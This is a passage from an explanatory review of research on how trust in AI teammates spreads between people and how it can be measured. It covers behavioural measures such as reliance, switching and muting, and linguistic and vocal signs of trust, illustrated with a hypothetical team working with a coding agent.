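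Interviews also suggest that people can pass trust or distrust in an AI on to their teammates. In *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams about how they reacted when a teammate spread trust or distrust in an AI teammate. Trust or distrust could spread faster, through various social and cognitive processes, when the person spreading it was trustworthy. Interviews can show how people explain these reactions, but they cannot measure how much anyone's trust changed.

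Some of the spreaders that Duan and colleagues studied were AI teammates, which makes their influence harder to judge. If Hanna's company adds a second agent to review the first one's code, the reviewer's approval is useful only if she has grounds to trust the reviewer. If both agents run on the same model, they may miss the same errors, so the approval may add little.

### Does distrust spread more easily?

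Duan and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment with two linked teams at different US sites. Each team had two humans and one AI, and flew simulated reconnaissance missions with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams.

Within a team, people came to trust or distrust the AI by interacting with it directly. Between teams, their opinions of it were more vulnerable to distrust spread by word of mouth. This makes sense, because people outside the team have little experience of their own to check a warning against, unlike those who work with the AI every day. For example, an engineer elsewhere in Hanna's company who has never used the agent may remember only hearing that it once paid customers twice.

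Participants also trusted spreaders from their own team more than those from the other team, but distrust still crossed between teams. The experiment had only 40 participants, and because they influenced one another, it provides weaker evidence than a study of 40 people working separately would.

There are reasons to expect distrust to spread more easily than trust and to last longer. If Hanna heeds a false warning, she wastes an hour reading good code, but if she believes false praise, she may spend the weekend reversing refunds. Distrust can also go uncorrected. If Joel's warning leads Hanna to stop giving the agent database work, she will not see whether it would have done that work well.

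Even so, teammates can influence each other without reaching the same opinion. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulated teams whose members had their own experiences with automation and also talked to each other. In the simulation, as in data from human participants, members' trust did not settle at similar levels. Small differences could lead to different endpoints. Earlier research had assumed that members' trust converges over time, but most of those studies lasted only hours or days.

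Hanna and Joel's trust in the agent could diverge in this way after a single unlucky event. Suppose the agent makes its first bad mistake on Hanna's work. She gives it only simple tasks from then on, while Joel gives it harder ones and sees it succeed. A month later they disagree about what it can do, and each can cite their own experience. Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or shared displays of the automation's performance, which would let teammates compare such experiences. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from a model rather than a trial of debriefs.

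Distrust can spread from person to person, and also from one agent to another in a single person's mind. Some researchers think that people judge all the agents in a team as one system, so that a failure by one lowers trust in the others. Others think that people judge each agent separately. According to Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026), Chung and Yang found that some people showed no bias, some let their view of one agent pull their view of another towards it (assimilation), and some pushed the two views apart (contrast). Assimilation was more common than contrast. If a teammate assimilates, Joel's complaint about one agent could also lower that teammate's trust in another agent that Joel has never mentioned.

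### When the AI corrects a colleague

An AI can also change how much people trust a human colleague. If the agent finds a mistake in Joel's instructions, Hanna learns that the agent can catch such mistakes and that Joel makes them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested who gains and who loses trust after such a correction.

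The 157 participants played students who needed a course schedule for the next semester. They followed a simulated exchange with a human adviser, presented as screenshots and messages, and could not check the rules themselves. In three of the six versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser did not notice at first. In one of these, there was no AI, and the adviser found the problem later by consulting a rule book. In another, the adviser asked an AI to check the choice. In the third, an AI that monitored the exchange raised the problem automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

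Afterwards, the 109 participants whose version included an AI rated the adviser, the AI and the two together on three matching statements. The table shows how much of the variation in each rating was associated with the adviser's mistake. Where the effect was significant, the mistake lowered the rating.

| Statement | Adviser | Adviser and AI together | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is trustworthy | 8% | 4% | Not significant |
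| Gives a good feeling when relied on | 11% | 3%, not significant | Not significant |
| Presents information I can trust | 11% | 6% | Not significant |

Participants trusted the adviser less after the mistake and the pair slightly less, but catching the mistake did not detectably increase their trust in the AI. Across all 157 participants, the mistake also lowered ratings of the adviser's integrity and benevolence, although the adviser had shown no dishonesty or ill will. It lowered ratings of expertise more, explaining 13 per cent of the variation, against 6 per cent for integrity and 4 per cent for benevolence.

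Participants had good reason to trust the adviser less, since someone who misses one invalid course may miss another. It is harder to say whether they should have trusted the AI more. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may have thought the AI was following a procedure rather than using judgement when it made the correction, especially as it didn't indicate how confident it was. The AI was also right every time it intervened, so participants never saw a failure that would have made its success more impressive. An AI that found a subtle error in a medical diagnosis might get more credit.

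The AI may still have reduced how much a mistake hurt people's opinion of the adviser. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to use the adviser again was 1.97 points lower after a mistake when there was no AI, 1.21 lower when the adviser called on the AI, and 0.61 lower when the AI monitored automatically. Ratings of expertise followed the same order. The differences between these arrangements were not statistically significant, but the study could have missed a modest effect. A further Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between the two arrangements with an AI, but it did not test whether having an AI was better than having none.

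Kim and colleagues infer from trust ratings that people continued to hold the human adviser responsible, but they did not ask participants who was responsible. The participants were also the adviser's clients rather than teammates, and saw only one exchange. They were more like an accounts manager who asks Hanna about a refund rule and watches the agent correct her answer. Joel, by contrast, knows what both Hanna and the agent can do.

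If teammates react in the same way, though, repeated corrections could weaken their influence on each other's trust in the agent. Each time the agent publicly corrects Joel, Hanna may trust Joel a little less and so give less weight to his opinion of the agent, including any well-founded warning. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a team that treats corrections as routine might avoid the effect.

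### Remarks that change the trust they report

A teammate's remark about an AI reveals what the speaker thinks and also influences how much others trust it. Suppose Joel writes in the team's chat that he would never merge the agent's refund code without reading it. Hanna then checks the next change more closely, finds a clumsy function that she would otherwise have let pass, and replies that he was right. Joel takes her reply as a second opinion and ends up distrusting the agent more than he did when he wrote the message. A manager who reads the chat and counts two independent judgements would be mistaken, because Joel's remark led to Hanna's.

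Experimenters can use this effect deliberately. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) analysed wording from a study in which a trained confederate expressed high, neutral or low trust in an AI while 42 participants played a resource allocation game with them both. Outside the laboratory, people make such remarks for their own reasons. Joel may praise the agent because he recommended buying it, or criticise it because he wants the company to hire another engineer. The model in *TIP* assumes that people report their trust truthfully, so it would treat Joel's remarks as information about the agent even when he had these other motives.

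Actions that colleagues can see can also express one person's trust in the agent and influence other people's. If the team agrees to let the agent's help-page changes through and Hanna merges one without reading it, she may trust the agent or may only be respecting the decision. Cohen and colleagues note that a person who carries out a team's joint decision may do so for social reasons. Joel sees only the merge, so he may think Hanna trusts the agent more than she does.

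An AI teammate can also shape the team's conversation. In the experiment described in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), an AI assistant drew a team's attention to the aspects of the task it mentioned and affected the words members used, even when it was unhelpful and they trusted it less. Members generally saw the assistant as an outsider, and the researchers suggest that its presence may have strengthened the bond between the humans by creating a sense of "us vs. them". If so, when Hanna and Joel joke about the agent's latest mistake, they may be expressing friendship as much as distrust of the agent.

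A researcher or manager who wants to know what each person thinks of the agent can ask them separately before they discuss it. Once Hanna and Joel have talked, each one's opinion will influence the other's answers, even in private.

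## How does trust show in what people do?

A manager can watch how Hanna and Joel work with the coding agent instead of asking what they think of it. Behaviour can be a more objective sign of trust than a questionnaire answer, because it doesn't depend on how well people describe their own attitudes. But people rarely act for a single reason, so their behaviour is good evidence of trust only if they had another option and stood to lose something if the AI failed.

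### Behaviours and their other causes

The table lists the main behaviours that researchers treat as signs of trust, including a lack of monitoring.

| Behaviour | How researchers record it | What could produce it besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | How often a person lets the AI's work stand without stepping in | A heavy workload, too little time to step in, or a manager's order |
| Compliance | The share of the AI's recommendations that a person follows | Low confidence in one's own judgement, or having reached the same answer independently |
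| Delegation | How often a person gives the AI a task they could have kept | Dull work, more urgent work elsewhere, or nobody else who can do the task |
| Little monitoring | Time spent reading the AI's work, logs opened, glances at a robot | Tiredness, distraction, or automatic checks that seem to make reading unnecessary |
| Sharing information | The number and content of the messages and files a person gives the AI | A task that requires it, or an AI that has not responded |
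| Accepting risk | The money, points or safety that a person stakes on the AI | A taste for risk, or a loss that somebody else would bear |

Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* that researchers can easily confuse compliance with reliance. A person who complies has seen the AI's advice and may simply have found its reasons convincing. Nguyen and colleagues also cite evidence that people with a heavier workload may accept a machine's suggestions more often without trusting it more.

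Time pressure can have a similar effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, measured the weight that 28 participants gave to an AI's advice by how far they moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. The average weight rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, although a time limit gives people no reason to think better of an AI. Participants who were more confident in their own decisions beforehand gave the advice slightly less weight, but this result was only borderline significant.

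Some people rely on an AI because they cannot do the work without it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a designer who was the participant least comfortable delegating to AI but lacked the expertise to make the necessary judgements alone. The designer completed 63 per cent of the task with the AI, then rated their confidence in the result 1 out of 5.

What monitoring shows about a person's trust depends on what they check and why. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence behind an AI's advice more reported relying on the AI less, while those who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on it more. Hanna might also read every line of the agent's code for reasons unrelated to trust, such as following company policy or learning a new programming language.

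The loans in the Checkmate game have real stakes, which rules out some of these explanations. But a banker who lends generously may just enjoy gambling. A researcher can check for this by offering the same person a similar bet on a coin toss.

### Agreement, switching and appropriate reliance

The most common way to study compliance is to count how often people's decisions match an AI's advice. The result depends heavily on which decisions the researcher counts.

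Suppose Joel has to decide whether a shop should pay or refuse each of 100 disputed refund claims. He records his own decision, sees the AI's, and then makes a final one. He and the AI initially agree on 70 claims. On the other 30, he switches to the AI's answer 12 times and keeps his own 18 times.

Final agreement = (70 + 12) / 100 = 82%

Switching rate = 12 / 30 = 40%

The switching rate measures the AI's influence on Joel better than the figure of 82 per cent does, because it covers only the claims on which following the AI meant changing his mind. He might have made 70 of the decisions counted in the 82 per cent the same way without any AI, so that figure may overstate his trust.

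Neither figure tells us whether he was right to follow it. Suppose that the AI turns out to have been right in 20 of the 30 disagreements:

| | Joel switched | Joel kept his answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, Joel wrong at first | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| AI wrong, Joel right at first | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 30 |

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced two measures of appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer is wrong switch to the AI's correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer is right keep it when the AI's advice is wrong.

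Relative AI reliance = 10 / 20 = 50%

Relative self-reliance = 8 / 10 = 80%

Joel can tell good advice from bad to some extent, since he switched in 10 of the 20 cases where the AI was right and only 2 of the 10 where it was wrong. A colleague who switched in 8 of the 20 and 4 of the 10 would have the same overall agreement and switching rates without being able to tell good advice from bad.

Even so, Joel ended up with the right answer on only 18 of the 30 claims (10 good switches and 8 good refusals). If he had switched every time, he would have been right on 20. He was too reluctant to follow this AI, and lost 10 right answers by refusing correct advice while gaining only 8 by refusing incorrect advice. Switching every time would still not be appropriate reliance under Schemmer and colleagues' definition, which requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act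 on the difference.

A high score on both measures doesn't show how much Joel trusts the AI, either. He might reject its bad advice just because he knows the refund rules.

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches:

- In ten studies, researchers counted any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and any rejection of right advice as under-reliance, whatever the person had thought at first. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view.
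- Another ten used the measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced.
- The remaining two took a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence improved people's decisions or made them worse.

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose that Joel and the AI were both wrong on 7 of the 70 claims on which they agreed from the start. On the traditional view, he accepted wrong advice in 9 of 17 cases, an over-reliance rate of 53 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues would leave out the 7 shared mistakes, because the AI's advice did not change his answers. They would count only the 2 of 10 cases in which he switched to the AI's wrong answer, a rate of 20 per cent. A formula in the appendix to the review divides the same 2 cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 7 per cent. Readers who compare over-reliance rates across studies therefore need to check what the researchers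 divided by.

The labels also vary. When Joel switches from a wrong answer to a right one, this counts as "correct AI reliance" under one approach and "beneficial over-reliance" under another.

Counting right and wrong advice separately can also change how we interpret an improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations showed no sign of helping people recognise bad advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If an AI is usually right, people can improve their overall score by following it more often, even if they learn nothing about when it fails.

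These measures suit an adviser better than a teammate. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave a first answer before seeing the AI's, and most tasks had a fixed right answer. Hanna, by contrast, reads the agent's refund code without first writing her own, and the agent's code can be partly right. Most participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

### Muting an AI teammate

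People who delegate to an AI must decide before they have an answer to judge. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how the same people delegated and adopted advice. They ran two trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Before playing, each team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents. The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind those of late 2026.

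For some questions, a moderator read out a series of clues, and any player or AI could interrupt with an answer. A correct answer earned ten points and a bonus question. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and shut all its members out of the question. Teams could mute an AI to stop it from interrupting for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

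Leaving an AI unmuted was close to trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because the team could lose points through an answer it had never seen. Teams' decisions followed the evidence fairly well. They muted an AI less when it had recently been accurate, and eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. Those eight teams achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight, though this is an estimate because nobody knows whether a human would have answered correctly if the AI had stayed silent.

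The teams' timing was worse. Only 9 per cent of mutings came at the best moment, while 73 per cent came too late and 18 per cent too early. The early mutings came almost ten questions too soon on average, which cost those teams the AI's help for about half a game. Muting required a deliberate action, so teams absorbed in the game may have muted late without trusting the AI too much.

A muted AI still suggested answers to bonus questions, so teams could distrust its judgement about when to interrupt but still use its knowledge. A single trust score would not capture this difference.

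On the bonus questions, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of their two AIs before giving a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8 to 81.7 per cent. When they had no answer or were not confident in the one they had, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3 per cent of the time.

This is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, because a wrong bonus answer earned no points. A team without an answer had nothing to lose by borrowing one, even from an AI it considered poor. Borrowing would be much better evidence of trust if wrong answers lost points and teams could pass.

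Teams were much more likely to turn down an AI's help when they were confident in their first answer. Gor and colleagues calculated how often a team that started out wrong failed to switch when at least one AI had offered the right answer. The rate was 3.9 per cent overall, but 16.9 per cent for confident teams and 1.1 per cent for unsure ones. All the teams drew on the same pool of AIs, so differences in trust probably explain little of the gap.

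An AI could also make a team more likely to keep its answer by agreeing with it. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team stayed wrong 64.5 per cent of the time, though there were only 31 such cases. These teams may just have gone with the majority, so counting how often they rejected the correct AI could overstate their distrust of it.

### First choices and questionnaires

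A behaviour with several causes can still help predict what a person will do next. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) used data from three earlier experiments to test whether behaviour predicts compliance better than a questionnaire does. In each experiment, participants searched buildings with a simulated robot, which went in first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. The gear always worked but took a little time to put on. Participants who met a threat without it "died" and lost far more time.

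Before the search, participants completed the Disposition to Trust Inventory, a set of 12 statements about people, such as "Most people are honest in their dealings with others." Gurney and colleagues compared the inventory with a simple behavioural measure, whether a participant followed the robot's first recommendation, as predictors of how often the participant complied in the remaining buildings.

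The table shows what share of the variation in later compliance each statistical model explained. The baseline model's only predictor is the version of the experiment that participants took part in.

| Dataset | Baseline | With the inventory | With the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 online participants, 24 buildings | 42.0% | 42.2% | 45.2% |
| 49 West Point cadets, 120 buildings | 4.7% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
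| 148 online participants, 45 buildings | 4.0% | 9.6% | 12.5% |

People's first choice significantly improved the prediction of their later compliance in all three datasets. Those who followed the first recommendation later complied more often than those who ignored it, by about 9, 4 and 12 percentage points. The inventory made no significant difference in the first two datasets. In the third, each extra point on the inventory went with about 5 percentage points less compliance, the opposite of the expected direction.

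The inventory also did not predict the first choice in any of the datasets. This is only weak evidence against the 1995 model, which gives propensity to trust its greatest weight at the start, because the inventory was designed for online shopping and its statements are about people rather than robots.

Later behaviour was sometimes more informative than the first choice. In the third dataset, people who followed the robot's recommendation immediately after its first mistake complied about 19 percentage points more often from then on. Among the cadets, however, compliance during the whole first mission did not predict compliance in later missions. The cadets worked with a different robot in each mission, so what they learned about one may not have carried over. There may also have been too few cadets to detect an effect.

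Early compliance unsurprisingly predicts later compliance in the same game. Someone who is impatient, or who has misunderstood the penalty for dying, will probably make similar choices in the second building and the forty-fifth. Gurney and colleagues suggest that early behaviour may reflect people's predisposition to trust more accurately than the inventory does. That follows only if compliance is a good sign of trust, and they acknowledge that the two don't align perfectly.

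Compliance in this game also combines two different acts. Putting on gear because the robot recommends it risks only a short delay, while going in without gear because the robot reports that the building is safe risks a virtual life if its sensors are wrong. A cautious person who distrusts the robot and wears gear in every building will still comply with every warning, so following the all-clear is much better evidence of trust.

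What people do can also change how trustworthy they think an AI is. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) analysed ratings from two of the same experiments. The robot's advice followed a fixed sequence, so differences in results among participants with the same version of the robot came from their own decisions. Those who made more correct decisions generally thought better of the robot. In an analysis of 199 people, those whose share of correct decisions was 10 percentage points higher rated the robot's benevolence about 0.3 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. If Hanna catches all the agent's errors this month, she may think better of the agent as a result.

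### Moving in step with a robot

People who share a space with a robot can also show trust in other ways, such as how close they stand to it. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that robots on dangerous missions could use such signs to estimate their teammates' trust, because the teammates have no time to fill in a questionnaire. Trust may be falling if a person delegates fewer tasks to the robot, monitors it more closely, manually overrides it more often or stands farther away. Gaze may also indicate trust, though a longer look could mean that the person feels either secure or uncertain.

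Their most unusual proposal is to measure movement synchrony, or how similarly a person and a robot speed up and slow down. The evidence comes from an experiment by Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*. Twenty-two members of the public worked with two wheeled robots, secretly operated by experimenters, to search a large room for damage to imaginary gas pipes. Participants did some inspections alone and called a robot to help with others. For half of the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes midway through the search.

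Ultrasound beacons on the robots and on each participant's hard hat tracked their movements. Whenever a person and a robot were within two metres of each other, the researchers calculated the cross-approximate entropy of their speeds, which is higher when the two speeds follow less similar patterns. They compared the change in this measure from before to after the interruption with the change in each participant's answers to a trust questionnaire.

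Among participants who experienced the interruption, those who moved less in step with the blue robot afterwards lost more trust (correlation −0.65). The correlation for the red robot, which most participants used less, was −0.42 and not significant. In the group without an interruption, neither correlation was significant.

This is weak support for a new measure. Each group had usable movement data from only ten people, and only one of four correlations was significant (p = 0.04), so that result could easily be due to chance. The questionnaire also measured general trust rather than trust in each robot.

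Other signs in the same experiment would have been misleading. Participants stayed closer to the blue robot, apparently because an earlier demonstration had led them to start searching in its direction. Those whose robots stopped responding sent the blue robot about 18 messages on average, compared with 7 in the other group, yet they trusted the robots less at the end. They were repeatedly calling for help, so a computer that treated frequent contact as a sign of trust would have overestimated their trust.

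Webb and Hunt suggest that synchrony could give early warning that trust is falling when the robot has made no obvious mistake. Their experiment did not test this, because the robots' failure was obvious and participants rated their trust only before and after the search. To find out whether synchrony falls before trust, researchers would need to ask for ratings several times while a robot's performance gradually gets worse.

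## How does trust show in what people say?

Hanna and Joel write about the coding agent all day, in comments on its code, in the team's chat and in the instructions they give it. A manager or researcher could collect these messages without interrupting anyone with a questionnaire. But people rarely write them to report how much they trust the agent, so the manager or researcher has to decide which features of the language are signs of trust.

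People sometimes state their trust outright, as when Joel writes "I trust it with the help pages." Other signs are in their wording and voice, such as how positive the words are, whether Hanna calls the agent "he" or "it", whether she says "please", and how her pitch and pauses vary. Researchers can also ignore the content and study who speaks, how often, and how regular the messages are.

### Open questions instead of ratings

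Explicit statements of trust are the easiest signs to interpret, but people rarely make them. The doctoral thesis *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (Li, 2023) points out that telling a partner "I trust you" in the middle of a task would be unnatural. Such statements can also be insincere. If Joel writes "great work as always" on the morning after the double refunds, he means the opposite.

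In *Towards a Conversational Measure of Trust*, Li, Alsaid and colleagues (2020) proposed asking people for their views in open conversation. Trust is usually measured with rating scales, which they considered poorly suited to work in which people and agents interact continuously. An open question such as "What made you choose that procedure?" lets people raise whatever matters to them without prompting them to use the word "trust".

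Open answers can also show what people mean by trust. Li and Song (2026), in *Toward a Compositional Theory of Trust in Embodied Intelligence*, compared ways for software to group survey answers about trust in embodied agents, such as robots. One method used mathematics from quantum theory to represent how words combine into sentences. It produced ten groups of answers covering eight dimensions of trust, including calibrated trust. However, sorting answers by topic does not measure how much anyone trusts a robot, since a respondent who writes at length about reliability may be praising the robot or complaining about it.

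### Estimating trust from a conversation

Li's thesis tested whether software could estimate the *amount* of trust from people's answers. Li later published the experiment with Isabel Erickson, Ernest Cross and John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 definition of trust in automation. They had in mind long space missions, where slow communication with Earth would make crews depend more on an onboard agent.

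The 24 participants, 18 of them women, managed a simulated system that removes carbon dioxide from the air of a space station. A conversational agent named Bucky recommended which procedure to run, and participants could follow its advice or rely on their own training. All of Bucky's recommendations were correct for half of the tasks, and 20 per cent were correct for the other half.

After each of 12 tasks, Bucky asked six open questions, which participants answered aloud. They then completed a 12-item trust questionnaire. Their average trust was 5.78 out of 7 when Bucky was reliable and 4.37 when it was not.

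Li's software converted each answer into 20 features. Those based on words included the length of the answer and several scores for how positive or negative it was. The most elaborate score, context sentiment, took neighbouring words into account, so that "not happy" counted as negative. The acoustic features included:

- the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch;
- the formants, which are frequencies that the shape of the mouth and throat strengthens, and which differ between vowels;
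- the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a standard summary of how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies, adjusted to human hearing.

Li trained eight kinds of statistical model to predict the questionnaire ratings from these features, and tested each one on people whose answers weren't used to train it, so that it couldn't do well just by recognising a familiar voice. The best model using words alone explained 37 per cent of the variation in trust, and the best using voice alone explained 41 per cent. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, explained 71 per cent using both words and voice. A simple linear model with the same features explained only 26 per cent.

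The figure of 71 per cent is impressive. Judging by the size of the reported effect, Bucky's reliability alone accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so the random forest must have used more than signs that Bucky had given bad advice. But the sample was small, and Li compared 24 combinations of model and features on the same data. The best combination in such a comparison usually does worse on new data, so a test on new participants would give a better idea of its accuracy.

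The conversation was also unusually favourable to the method, because it was in effect an interview about the agent rather than ordinary talk between teammates. One question asked participants to describe Bucky's performance, and an answer like "it was terrible" is close to an explicit statement of distrust. Participants also filled in the questionnaire straight afterwards, so they may have tried to be consistent with what they had just said.

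Li also dropped answers with no positive or negative words, as well as all answers to a question about which procedure the participant had chosen. This left 810 of the 1,806 recorded segments. The same rules would probably exclude a larger share of messages from Hanna's team, where a typical message is "merged" or "tests pass".

### What trusting people sound like

Context sentiment was the most important feature in Li's best model, followed by several voice features. The table shows which feature values went with higher predicted trust.

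| Feature | Higher predicted trust when |
|---|---|
| Context sentiment | More positive |
| First, second and third formants | Higher |
| Fourth formant | Lower |
| Average MFCC | Lower |
| Variation in pitch | Either low or high |

The sentiment result is unsurprising, since people tend to speak well of an agent that has helped them. The formant result is harder to explain. Li suggests that trust may be a positive, excited state that changes the voice, or that people smile more when they trust, which raises the first two formants. The result could also come from word choice, because the vowel in "bat" has higher first and second formants than the vowel in "boot". A feature that seems to measure tone of voice may therefore partly measure vocabulary.

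Earlier research that Li cites linked lower pitch to greater trust, but in Li's study the most important features included variation in pitch, not average pitch. Li takes this as a sign that trusting people speak in a livelier way. The U-shaped relationship between pitch variation and trust doesn't really support that, because very even voices also went with high trust.

In *A Study on the Manifestation of Trust in Speech* (2021), a different group of researchers used speech to detect which of two virtual assistants a person was talking to. To induce trust or distrust, they told people that previous users had given the assistant a high or a low score. People then answered factual questions with the assistant's help, and it reinforced their expectation by answering all of their questions correctly or only some of them.

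*Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (2020) analysed laboratory sessions in which 50 people used two versions of a virtual assistant in random order. Software could tell from a person's speech which version they were using with up to 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The speech features it used had earlier helped to identify speech addressed to infants and non-native speakers, which suggests an explanation other than distrust. People may speak more slowly and clearly to an assistant that seems slow to understand, regardless of what they would trust it to do.

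Human listeners did much worse. *Trust-UBA* (2020), which describes the recordings, reports that expert listeners agreed very little when they judged a speaker's trust from sound alone. The signal that software detects may be too faint or too unfamiliar for people to notice. Since experts agreed so little, Joel should be wary of concluding from Hanna's tone on a call that she has lost faith in the agent.

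*Believe It or Not* analysed interviews in which some answers were lies and the interviewers marked whether they believed each answer. Several acoustic features of the interviewers' speech differed depending on whether they trusted the interviewee. But believing that somebody is telling the truth is different from believing that an assistant knows the capital of Peru, so the same features may not indicate trust in an assistant's knowledge.

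Much of the older research is less relevant because it is about how *trustworthy* a speaker or writer seems. Li cites studies in which people found longer dating profiles and loan requests more trustworthy, and notes that little is known about whether people who trust others write more or less. They might well write less. For example, if Hanna trusts the agent, she has fewer questions about its code.

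### "He", "it" and "please"

People sometimes talk about a machine as if it were a person. *The Dynamics of Trust and Verbal Anthropomorphism in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Cohen, Demir and colleagues, 2021) examines whether this is a sign of trust, using 22 teams that flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft. In each team, one participant planned the route and another took the photographs. Both believed the pilot was a "synthetic" agent, but it was a trained experimenter using a limited vocabulary. All three communicated by text chat during ten 40-minute missions.

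Two experimenters read the messages as they arrived and marked those that personified or objectified the pilot. Personifying included calling the pilot "he", "she" or "they", asking what it felt, and using polite words such as "please" and "sorry". Objectifying meant calling the pilot "it" or "synthetic agent". The experimenters agreed fairly well about objectifying (a kappa of 0.74) but less well about personifying (0.51). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

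From the second mission on, the researchers sometimes made a participant's display stop working, or had the pilot give wrong information or take a wrong action. The photographers trusted the pilot less after the second session than after the first. Personifying messages also became less common from the second mission to the eighth and ninth, while objectifying messages increased. Cohen and colleagues suggest the team members came to see the pilot as more of a tool as they noticed its failures.

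The evidence for these trends is weak. The overall tests showed no significant change in either kind of message across the missions, so the trends come from comparing individual pairs of missions. Ten missions make 45 pairs for each kind of message, and about two of the 45 would look significant by chance. The researchers also asked about trust only twice, too few times to tell whether the wording changed when trust did.

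Both kinds of message became more common in the last mission, when a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while claiming to follow orders. This is hard to reconcile with a measure that treats the two kinds as opposites. People may have talked about the pilot more because it was behaving strangely.

Three of the four researchers later compared the messages of 44 participants in this kind of task with their questionnaire answers. People who objectified the pilot more tended to find it less trustworthy and less human-like, but personifying it was not correlated with trust. Neither kind of message was related to the team's performance. The researchers suggest that people personify machines to make communication easier.

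Politeness in particular may reflect habit rather than trust. Hanna may write "could you please rerun the tests" because she writes to everyone that way. Calling the agent "it" could be better evidence, but only where people have a real choice of pronoun. They had one in the experiment, because pilots are usually people. But "it" is the ordinary English word for a piece of software, so Hanna's use of it is weak evidence unless she used to call the agent something else.

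### The pattern of exchange

A computer can record who wrote to whom and when without analysing what the messages say. Cohen and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of their experiment, in which Demir and colleagues (2021) related such patterns to trust. Trust was higher when the team's communication was predictable and timely. After the pilot failed, abnormal communication prevented trust from recovering properly. The decline in trust was related to the pilot's own failures and not to display failures, so participants apparently did not blame the pilot for broken equipment.

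These patterns reflect the pilot's own messages as well as its teammates' trust in it. When the pilot answers late, the exchange becomes less regular and its teammates have a reason to trust it less, so the pattern is then a cause of low trust. To use the patterns as a sign of trust, researchers would need to separate people's messages from the machine's and account for how well the mission is going.

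Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people who trust an AI may steadily share sensitive task information with it, and that changes in how often and how deeply they communicate may show trust developing. The number of messages is an ambiguous sign of trust, though, because people may also be asking for help, as they were in the gas-pipe search.

Unprompted messages may be a better sign of trust than the total number of messages. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues examined how trust relates to "anticipatory pushing", which means sending a teammate information it will need before it asks. This behaviour has more than one explanation, though. If Hanna tells the agent about a bank holiday in advance, she may expect it to use the information well, or she may doubt that it would have checked.

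### Empathy, morality and emotion in team messages

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs of trust in the content of messages from real teams. Their data came from Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA in which AI agents advised human teams. Participants had rated how much they trusted the AI's recommendations and its explanations, and how much they trusted that it had improved the team's performance and coordination.

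The researchers used software to score the messages for empathy, moral and subjective language, and emotion. Language models detected empathetic responses such as agreeing or making a suggestion. Word lists identified moral themes such as harm, fairness and authority, and other programs scored sentiment, toxicity and particular emotions. The table shows the main links between these scores and the trust ratings.

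| Content of the messages | Link with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Agreeing or neutral responses | Higher trust |
| Suggestions | Lower trust and lower ratings of coordination |
| Wording with positive connotations | Higher ratings of performance and coordination |
| Moral language about harm | Higher trust in recommendations and higher ratings of coordination |
| General moral language | Lower on some ratings |
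| Joy | Higher trust in recommendations, and higher ratings of performance and coordination |
| Sadness | Lower on the same three |

Nguyen and colleagues describe these links as effects of what the teams said. They used causal structure learning, in which software searches for the diagram of arrows between variables that best accounts for how those variables vary together. Each arrow's weight shows how strong the link is and whether it is positive or negative.

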